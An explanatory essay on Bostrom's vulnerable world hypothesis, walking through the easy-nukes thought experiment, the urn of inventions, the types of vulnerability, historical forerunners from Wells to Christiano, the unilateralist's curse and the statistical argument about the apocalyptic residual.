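# The easy-nukes thought experiment and the apocalyptic residual

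## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its forerunners

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world order changes greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated as a working paper in 2018, while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. In the article's best-known part, the "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He answers that civilization would almost certainly have come to ruin, because a small fraction of people would use such a bomb even though most never would. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual"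 for the actors who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

The easily made bomb in the thought experiment is not possible. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. But physicists in the early 1930s could not have known whether a bomb would be hard or easy to make. Bostrom worries that every new line of research also risks revealing a weapon that is easy to make.

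### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as repeatedly drawing balls from a giant urn, in which each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and he thinks most of the balls drawn so far have been white, since the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. Nuclear weapons, as they turned out, were a gray ball. A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

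The most important rule in the urn metaphor is that a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn. People can ban an invention or decline to use it, but the knowledge of how to make it remains, and if they forget it, someone can rediscover it. So if the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually draw it. Bostrom describes humanity's present strategy as hoping that there is no black ball.

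The words "that invents it" also matter, because many peoples have been ruined by somebody else's inventions, while self-inflicted cases are rarer and smaller. Bostrom counts the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest as something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. As self-inflicted cases, he mentions the Easter Islanders and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who in Jared Diamond's account cut down their own forests and then suffered collapse, but he treats these as local populations. He also uses "technology" broadly, to include institutions, ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so in principle a black ball could be an idea.

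Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what to draw from the urn. As a general claim, this is a bit too quick. If there is no black ball, luck played no part, and a run of safe draws looks the same whether or not the urn contains one. His claim is stronger for nuclear weapons. The physicists who worked out fission did not know beforehand how hard a bomb would be to build, and they would have made the same discoveries, in the same spirit, if it had been easy.

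### What the hypothesis states

Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom writes that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for a world order like the present one, and he gives it three features.

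The first feature is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching for destructive acts and stopping them before they happen. No state can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on its territory to commit illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motives. The world's many actors have a wide and recognizably human range of aims. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

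Scholars of international relations already use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers incomplete control within states, where even competent governments try to prevent rape and murder and do not fully succeed. For easy nukes, this incomplete control within states is what matters. A society can survive a murder rate above zero as long as each murderer can kill only a few people, but it could not survive with the same police and the same murderers if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home.

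The definition also differs from the urn metaphor, in which a ball's color depends only on the ball. Under the definition, whether a technology devastates civilization depends on both the technology and the world order, so the glass-and-battery bomb might be a black ball in the 1930s and a gray one in a society able to stop anybody from assembling it. Bostrom uses "stabilization" to mean changing the world order enough to keep a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe, and he states that the hypothesis, even if true, does not mean that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability can also end without such a change, if someone invents an affordable protection or technology regresses so far that nobody can build the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The stabilizing changes that Bostrom has in mind, far stronger policing and global governance, are the most disputed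 part of his article.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Nothing in the twentieth century reached either threshold. With roughly eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom calculates that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered a few years later.

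Bostrom deliberately set this bar far below human extinction. He sketches a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but sets it aside. He wants to know whether life in the semi-anarchic default condition could go badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and that doesn't require extinction. A person who detests government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower bar does make the hypothesis easier to satisfy than the talk of black balls suggests, since a civilization that loses 15 percent of its people is terribly hurt but not wiped out.

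Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and says that arguing for it is not his main purpose. He adds that it would be unreasonable, given the evidence, "to be at all confident" that it is false. This modest position is hard to attack, because a critic needs grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is wrong, not just doubts about it. The hypothesis is also hard to test. Bostrom gives no date for "at some point" and no number for "extremely likely", so another peaceful decade would barely count against it. He accepts that the hypothesis cannot settle policy by itself and that other strong considerations would have to be weighed.

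In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks Bostrom was right to leave the question open, and offers a rough converse he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Nielsen points out that a continuum of positions lies between the two hypotheses. For example, someone who puts the chance of a black ball at one in three accepts neither.

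### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could ruin the civilization that invents it into four types, according to who does the damage and why.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who intend no harm use it because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the costs. Bostrom calls this type "surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that sets off a self-sustaining conversion of the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Analysts put the chance of that at practically zero, but such calculations can be wrong. Before the American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

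In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Suppose the Cold War superpowers had been able to track each other's missile submarines and destroy them all at once, so that whoever attacked first would escape retaliation. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have had reason to strike for fear that the other was about to.

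In Type-2b, "worse global warming", many actors, such as drivers and factory owners, each have an incentive to do a little damage. None could cause devastation alone, but the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

Easy nukes is the model for Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Ordinary people have no incentive to cause this destruction. This separates Type-1 from both kinds of Type-2, where the trouble comes from normal motives such as fear, money and convenience, and where better incentives would change most people's behavior. Better incentives have much less effect on a person who is willing to blow up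 a city despite great harm to himself.

Type-1 is dangerous because the capability has spread so widely. Bostrom argues that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful of them to have the means, but a large enough population would include someone who would use them. He singles out synthetic biology as a real field that might produce such a discovery, so the weapon need not be a bomb.

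In 2021 Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe retold the argument for general readers in the *Aeon* essay *How vulnerable is the world?* They kept the urn, easy nukes and the statement that the hypothesis is an open question, but dropped Type-0 and gave no threshold for devastation. The essay's claim that at some level of technology civilization "almost certainly gets destroyed" is therefore looser than the 2019 article's, which is the better version to argue with.

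### Forerunners

The fear that science would put mass destruction into private hands is older than the atomic bomb. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, airmen drop "atomic bombs" on Berlin that keep erupting long after they land, losing half their force every seventeen days. The war is between states, and governments cause nearly all of the destruction. But the narrator, looking back, remarks that "Destruction was becoming so facile that any little body of malcontents could use it". He adds that a man could by then carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and that this was disrupting policing. Wells doesn't develop the point further, but it is an early version of the easy-nukes idea, published thirty-one years before Hiroshima. The physicist Leo Szilard, the protagonist of Bostrom's imagined history, read the novel in 1932, a year before he conceived the nuclear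 chain reaction.

The question became more general after atomic bombs had been used in war. In its entry on the hypothesis, the online forum LessWrong cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as an early expression of the idea. Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must inevitably destroy itself. Like Bostrom's question, this applies to every scientific society. But Russell was concerned with great-power war and proposed abolishing war, which puts him closer to Type-2a than to easy nukes.

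In the early 1990s, some people were calling for technology to deflect asteroids on a collision course with the Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan saw that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. According to the Nautilus article *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*, he reasoned that the odds of needing to deflect a dangerous asteroid in any fifty-year period are about 1 in 10,000, or once in 500,000 years, and that the probability of somebody misusing the technology is almost certainly larger. Sagan had no way of measuring the chance of misuse, but his argument required only that it exceed a hundredth of a per cent over the same period. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, also concluded that the risk of impact is real but the technology to divert the asteroid is more dangerous.

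Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot*, also from 1994, brought this to a wide public. According to the magazine Skeptic, he told the story of the people of Camarina in Greek Sicily, who drained a marsh to improve public health and lost the barrier that had kept their enemies out. Sagan also considered who might cause harm with the technology, including a murderous dictator, a victim of ethnic violence bent on revenge, a religious fanatic eager for the Day of Judgment, and careless technicians. Apart from the technicians, this list is close to an early version of the apocalyptic residual. But the technology is not easy to obtain, because steering an asteroid takes a space program, and few fanatics will ever have access to one.

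Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that mass destruction could become easy. In his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, protected information or large-scale facilities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and for the first time the worst accidents and abuses would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy thought the world was lucky that one such individual, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski's homemade bombs killed three people in a seventeen-year campaign.

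This is very nearly a Type-1 vulnerability, except that Joy thought the new technologies were so dangerous because they could copy themselves, as an engineered organism can and a bomb cannot. Easy nukes shows that self-replication is not required if enough people each set off a bomb. Joy and Bostrom also disagree about what to do. Joy wanted "relinquishment", a decision to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. He was encouraged by the United States' abandonment of biological weapons, which he attributed to the fear that others could easily copy them. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is hardly realistic and would be ruinous if anyone achieved it. Joy also thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. More than twenty-five years later nobody has built one, but his point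 about knowledge and small groups does not depend on that prediction.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, covered much of the same ground in *Our Final Hour* (2003). He put the odds that present civilization would survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. That figure is his judgment about many hazards combined, so it doesn't estimate the risk from a technology like easy nukes. His more useful contribution was to give error the same weight as terror. If thousands of people can handle something capable of killing millions, careless people are a danger as well as malicious ones.

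By 2016 the discussion had reached people who worked on AI. In the blog post *Handling destructive technology*, Paul Christiano (2016), who researched how to keep advanced AI under human control, argued that success in that work would only be "delaying the inevitable" as far as the need for global coordination was concerned, though he thought the work well worth doing. He saw AI as one destructive technology in a series, and a world that survived it without learning to coordinate would be just as unable to coordinate when the next one arrived. Earlier writers had mostly worried about particular inventions, while Christiano focused on whether human institutions could cope with whatever arrived. Bostrom thanks him, among many others, for comments on the 2019 article.

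Nearly every part of the hypothesis had therefore appeared before Bostrom wrote. The LessWrong entry describes the earlier versions as neither precisely defined nor rigorously analyzed, and Nielsen knows of no in-depth treatment before Bostrom's. Both assessments seem fair. Joy discusses terrorists, laboratory accidents, arms races and robots that displace humanity within a few pages, as if they were a single danger. Bostrom's types separate them: the terrorist with a plague is Type-1, the accident may be Type-0, the arms race is Type-2a, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another. His definition includes a threshold and three background conditions, so critics can dispute particular clauses.

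Bostrom's naming of the apocalyptic residual may matter most for easy nukes. Sagan and Joy had pointed to frightening individuals, and the natural reply is that such people are very rare. Bostrom agrees, but he treats them as a fraction of a population and asks how much that fraction overlaps with the "empowered actors", the people with the skill, materials and opportunity to use the technology.

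## The easy-nukes story, step by step

The number of empowered actors in Bostrom's story grows from one, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, to millions. Bostrom stays close to real history for as long as he can, so readers can compare his story with actual events at each step.

### Szilard's dilemma

On 12 September 1933 Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. These events really happened, but in Bostrom's version Szilard then realizes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can be arranged to make a nuclear bomb.

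Szilard sees that he must keep this secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. Few will listen if he asks them to stop publishing without saying why, but explaining would spread the secret to the people best able to use it. Bostrom thinks it will get out either way, because as physics advances, any inventive science student will soon be able to work out what took a genius in 1933.

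The real Szilard faced a milder form of the same problem. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed his efforts from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. After the discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 he tried again in New York, where Enrico Fermi responded, "Nuts!" In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and chose to give his reasons, explaining that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Joliot's group did not answer, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

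Szilard's plan still came close to working. Fermi disliked it but agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues, and the Columbia University group asked a journal to hold back its papers. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to wait, and Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts. Then Joliot cabled that he would publish. His group believed in open science, feared that others would beat them to the results, and needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. They also thought the secret was already out, because an American press release had wrongly described their March result as a confirmation of earlier American work. Their next paper, in April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

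Joliot and Fermi could reasonably refuse because physicists then thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and was many years away. In the imagined history, Szilard could convince any doubter by setting off a bomb. But doing so would also make the secret harder to keep, because a physicist who knows such a bomb is possible is well on the way to finding out how to make one.

The next attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940, with France falling, American physicists set up a committee to screen papers on fission before publication, without help from the government. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare material they never had enough of. Weart concludes that late secrecy "may be far better than never". But it helped because the Allies only needed to stay ahead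 until the war ended. Delaying a bomb that anyone can make is worth much less, unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

### The letter and the ban

In both histories Szilard turns to his friend Albert Einstein, and they write to President Franklin Roosevelt. In Bostrom's version, the government takes the warning seriously after some committee wrangling. The real response was slower. The letter led to an advisory committee on uranium, which by Weart's account did almost nothing. When Szilard pressed the committee about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. According to *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American bomb program. The report also concludes that Szilard's secrecy campaign probably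 slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

The United States eventually built the bomb as fast as it could, spending more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars by Nielsen's estimate. It used the bomb to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and Bostrom thinks this would have taken only a year or two longer without spies. The two countries' combined arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had one.

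If household materials are enough, a government gains very little by winning a race to the bomb. Bostrom imagines Roosevelt trying to ban nuclear physics outside high-security government laboratories. The ban faces legal and political challenges, and the government cannot defend it properly because it cannot reveal the reason. If the ban passes anyway, university physics departments close, and many physicists lose their work and wonder what the danger is. Some of them figure it out, and some of those tell colleagues to impress them. Careless or disgruntled employees at the government laboratories leak the secret, and spies carry it abroad. Even if none of this happened, physicists in other countries would make the same discovery independently.

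*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a similar real case. In the fall of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not been involved in making the bomb set out to learn how it worked, using prewar scientific papers and the government's published history of the project. Their book manuscript described an approach to bomb design that the government still held secret. Officials could not ask for precise deletions without confirming which guesses were right. The scientists eventually agreed to drop the section. Bostrom's unemployed physicists would have no such published history and no explosions to show that a bomb was possible, but they have a much simpler thing to discover.

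Secrecy can itself be a clue. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one. Closing every physics department in America would be a much more obvious clue.

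### The unilateralist's curse

Some of Bostrom's leakers are vain, careless or disloyal, but the secret would probably get out even if everyone who knew it wanted only what was best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine cases where several well-meaning people can each take some step alone but disagree about whether it would do good. The decision falls to whoever thinks best of the step, and that person is the most likely to be overestimating it. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

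In the paper's model, publishing the secret has some true value V, which is negative if publication would be a mistake. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that any one person wrongly arrives at a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and his co-authors give an example in which V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16 per cent, and P reaches about 50 per cent with only four people. The same formula gives 82 per cent for ten people and 97 per cent for twenty.

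Publishing the recipe for an easy nuclear bomb would be a much worse mistake, so fewer people would make it. If V is −3, only about one person in 740 would, but P is still 74 per cent once a thousand people know. Real physicists talk to one another and make some of the same errors, which would lower these figures. The model also leaves out boasting, carelessness and spying, which would raise them.

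The paper's historical cases include *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries get the weapon. Szilard's pact of 1939 also fits fairly well, since most of the groups involved were willing to wait and the French group was not. The fit is imperfect because the French wanted credit and funding as well as the common good.

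As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information, discount their own judgment or defer to the group, as Fermi did. None of this helps much with easy nukes, because pooling information spreads the secret and deference fails as soon as one person refuses.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle throughout history would have made things better, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. The objection is a fair reason to doubt a general rule against acting alone, but it is less reassuring about easy nukes, where a single bad publication is enough to cause catastrophe, however many good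 ones came before it.

### Confiscation and the two endings

Once the secret is out, the government can still try to take away the ingredients. Bostrom expects little support for this at first, but strong support after a few cities have been bombed. Civilization depends too much on metal to eliminate it. The government could ban glass production and confiscate windowpanes, but broken glass would lie around for a long time. It could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs first. Meanwhile, a few people keep setting off bombs out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happens, and they destroy many cities.

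In the ending that Bostrom calls optimistic, the state survives. People abandon the cities, fallout makes many places uninhabitable, and nobody uses electricity or glass. The police pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone continuously, and they may execute people on the spot if they find them with forbidden materials.

In the pessimistic ending, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Famine and disease follow. The fighting may stop only when society is too damaged for anyone to assemble a bomb from stored materials or scrap. The survivors remember how to make the bombs and teach their children. The danger returns if civilization recovers enough to make sheet glass and generate electricity. Even if people have forgotten the method by then, they will rediscover it when they take up nuclear physics again.

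Bostrom gives no probabilities for these steps, and the details are guesswork. He also says little about the years between the discovery and the first attack, when a government that believed Szilard would have the best chance to intervene. But the story still makes its point if every plausible path is terrible, and given his assumptions it is hard to think of a good one.

### The assumptions behind the story

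The most obvious assumption is that the ingredients are widely available. If the bomb also needed one rare material, governments could guard that material without restricting physics. This is roughly how the real world works. The Pennsylvania scientists understood a good deal about the bomb and still could not have built one. Nielsen quotes the American weapon designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude bomb would be disturbingly simple for anyone who already had the nuclear material.

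Bostrom also assumes that nobody can take the knowledge back. If nobody else were likely to make the discovery, Szilard could have kept it secret. If the method were complicated, secrecy would at least delay others. The real bomb depended on a series of discoveries made in several countries between 1934 and 1940, so withholding one of them could set a rival back by years. The glass-and-battery bomb depends on a single fact that would fit in a short letter.

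A person can also make and use the bomb alone. Bostrom points out that it might take hundreds of bombers to devastate civilization rather than one city, but they would never have to meet or agree on anything. If each bomb instead took several hundred people, anyone who wanted to destroy a city would have to recruit the others, and any recruit might go to the police. The threat would then come mainly from states and large organizations, as it does now.

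Finally, there is no defense. If someone invented an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, easy nukes would become a serious crime problem that civilization could live with. Bostrom suspects that no such protection is possible. The closest thing in his story is the flight from the cities, which would reduce the number of people each bomb could kill but would also wreck the economy. A deep and lasting enough economic collapse counts as devastation by itself.

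### How easy and how destructive

Ease of use is a matter of degree, so Bostrom compares three variations on the story.

| Case | What it takes | What one use does | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, at the kitchen sink, in an afternoon | A portable thermonuclear bomb destroys a city | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A bulky device of a few kilotons destroys part of a city | Perhaps not quite |
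| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A biological agent released at one point kills billions | Yes |

The verdicts depend on whether total deaths, roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the deaths per attack, reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation of about 1.2 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a thermonuclear bomb in a large city kills four million people. It would then take 300 attacks to reach the threshold, which is easy to imagine if anyone can make the bomb in an afternoon. If a device of a few kilotons kills 30,000, it would take 40,000 attacks. At five people per device, 200,000 people would each have to work for a year without the police stopping them, which is very hard to believe. Bostrom expects most cities to escape in this case, although the threat from a well-resourced terrorist group would grow substantially. In the bio-doom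 case, one attack is enough to reach the threshold.

When each attack is more destructive, fewer are needed to devastate civilization, so the weapon can be harder to make and still pose that threat. Bostrom says a technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability either by making moderate harm extremely easy or by making extreme harm moderately easy. By "moderate" he means something like the loss of a city. He gives no exact boundary, and there must be many intermediate cases where the outcome depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

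Bostrom thinks that in the bio-doom case civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. The bio-doom case is also worse than easy nukes because one attack is enough to cause the devastation and may come without warning, a difference the multiplication leaves out. With easy nukes, devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, so the first few serve as a warning and governments can react, however brutally.

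### When a vulnerability opens and closes

Bostrom says that the period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy method, which may be well before anyone uses it. Nielsen describes a planet whose inhabitants would not know they were close to such a discovery. Its sands are grains of a flammable metal, but its atmosphere puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly ever seen fire. They become vulnerable once they understand enough chemistry, because any of them could then easily start a blaze that spreads across the planet.

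An affordable defense or technological regress would remove the vulnerability. In the pessimistic ending, regress removes it only until people relearn how to make glass and electric current. Bostrom notes that even regress might not be enough if many finished bombs outlast the ability to make new ones. The surveillance state of the optimistic ending is a crude form of stabilization. Anyone with a pane of glass and a battery could still build a bomb, so people are safe only while the policing continues.

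A vulnerability can also open gradually. Bostrom allows that a dangerous technology might at first need special equipment and training, and that several years might pass before an average person could master it. During those years, perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, and their employers could screen them closely. The easy-nukes story has a shorter interval of this kind, between Szilard's walk and the day an ordinary student can work out the method. Szilard and the government spend it trying to keep the secret.

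## The argument from the apocalyptic residual

Easy nukes ends in ruin only if enough people actually set off bombs. Bostrom argues in about a page that they would, and he doesn't rely on any particular terrorist group or ideology. His idea is statistical: among billions of people with different characters and circumstances, a few will choose almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating. He writes the argument as continuous prose, but it breaks up fairly naturally into five premises and a conclusion:

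1. A small fraction of people would cause mass destruction if they could.
2. In a large population, a small fraction is still a large number of people.
3. If the weapon is easy enough to make, many of those people are also empowered actors.
4. After a first attack, everybody knows that such attacks are possible, and the idea attracts more people.
5. The threat of punishment does not stop these people.
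6. So unless the police can stop nearly every attack beforehand, there will be enough attacks to devastate civilization.

### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom lists several motives for destroying a city: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and simply wanting to see what would happen. Most people with these motives don't long for the end of the world, though the word "apocalyptic" suggests they do. His definition concerns what people would do and how much they would sacrifice to do it, whatever their goals. Because it takes hundreds of bombs to ruin civilization in the easy-nukes story, a member of the residual only has to be willing to destroy one city.

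The residual is larger for easy nukes than for a weapon that kills billions at once. Somebody who hates one nation, or who wants a ransom, may have a reason to attack a city. He has much less reason to release a plague that would also kill his family and the people he is fighting for. Bostrom uses the same term in both cases and does not adjust for this difference. A fraction that seems reasonable for people who would destroy a city is probably too high for people who would kill everyone.

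Bostrom points to malicious hackers as a present-day comparison. Some have shut down a city's services for ransom, and others seem to act out of political conviction or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer. So the comparison supports the variety of motives on his list, but it doesn't show how many people have them. The records of real attackers are more direct evidence of that.

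### A small fraction of a large number

Bostrom writes that his conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers". According to this law, the share of people in a large group who have some trait will be close to the chance that any one person has it. Suppose each of eight billion people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being willing to destroy a city. The expected number of willing people is 8,000, and there is about a 95% chance that the actual number is between roughly 7,800 and 8,200. There is practically no chance that the world contains none.

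Bostrom writes "almost" because the law does not determine the chance that a given person is willing. If that chance were one in a trillion, we should expect nobody on Earth to be willing. He therefore adds the assumption that any randomly selected person has a "small but appreciable chance" of having such a motive. He calls the assumption plausible and supports it with a general remark about the diversity of human character. The statistics are beyond dispute, but the argument depends on this assumption.

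Later in the article, he calls it plausible that the residual, counting only people whom nothing would deter, includes "more than one person in a million". He gives no derivation for this rough estimate and cites no survey, crime statistics or count of past attackers. In a world of eight billion, the estimate implies more than 8,000 people.

Bostrom suggests that the easy-nukes scenario might require somebody from the residual in each of several hundred cities. If the number needed is 400, for example, a residual of one in 20 million would supply them from a population of eight billion. His estimate could therefore be twenty times too high and there would still be enough would-be attackers. But this assumes that all 400 can make the bomb, that nobody stops them, and that they spread out over 400 different cities. The margin shrinks quickly as the weapon gets harder to make.

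### The overlap with the empowered actors

Most people who have the means to destroy a city would never do it, so the threat depends on how many people have both the means and the desire. With a glass-and-battery bomb, nearly every adult is an empowered actor, so almost everyone in the residual has both. For a weapon that takes special training, the number depends on who gets trained.

Suppose 180,000 people have the necessary skill. If members of the residual are as common among them as in the general population, at one in a million, the expected number of dangerous specialists is 0.18, and the chance of at least one is about 16 per cent. If laboratories screen out nine in ten of them, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If instead destructive people are ten times as likely as others to seek the training, it rises to about 83 per cent. All three cases use Bostrom's one-in-a-million figure,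 so for weapons like this, who acquires the skill matters about as much as how many destructive people there are.

The absence of a rogue nuclear launch is hardly evidence against Bostrom's estimate. He cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, that for much of the Cold War officers several levels down the chain of command had authority to launch. Even more officers had the physical ability. None of them started a nuclear war on his own. But if 5,000 officers had the ability and one person in a million would use it, the expected number of rogue launchers is only 0.005, so their restraint is what anyone would expect even if Bostrom's estimate is right.

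### Imitation after the first attack

Many people who would be willing to destroy a city have presumably never considered it, because they have no way to do it. Bostrom thinks this would change after the first attack. Destroying a city would become a "culturally salient affordance", something everybody knows a person can do, and angry or deluded people would have an example to copy.

Bostrom does not try to measure this effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose 100 attacks would have happened anyway, and each attack inspires an average of 0.5 more. The first 100 inspire 50, those inspire 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If the average is 0.9, the total is 1,000. If the average is one or more, the number of attacks keeps growing until something stops it, such as mass arrests or the abandonment of the cities.

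An attack could also discourage imitation. The sight of a destroyed city might horrify some people who had only fantasized about violence, and the attack would bring in the harsh policing that Bostrom describes in the easy-nukes story. His argument depends less on imitation than on its other premises, since 8,000 independent attackers would be plenty. Imitation makes no difference for a weapon that can devastate civilization in one use.

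### Why deterrence fails

States control most violence by threatening to punish it. The threat works if the potential offender cares about the punishment and thinks it likely. A state can make arrest more likely and sentences heavier, but a person who expects to die in the explosion, or who thinks God has ordered it, has no reason to care. Bostrom therefore holds that deterrence is inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

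This does not apply equally to every motive on his list. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money. Someone merely curious about what would happen might lose interest if the police were certain to catch him. So the people who would destroy a city if they could get away with it must outnumber those who would do it regardless, and Bostrom's estimate of one in a million covers only the second group. If deterrence stops nine in ten people who would otherwise destroy a city, his estimate implies that there are more than ten such people in a million.

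Deterrence would still be worth having because it would prevent a large share of the attacks, but Bostrom argues that too many would remain for civilization to survive.

### What is true by definition

Part of this argument is true by Bostrom's definitions, so no evidence about human nature could refute it. A technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely, so a civilization in the semi-anarchic default condition that discovers one will very probably be devastated.

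Bostrom also includes the residual in his definition of the semi-anarchic default condition. A world without such people would fall outside that condition, so it would not be a counterexample to his claim about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Likewise, it is almost true by definition that punishment doesn't deter people who would act whatever happened to them.

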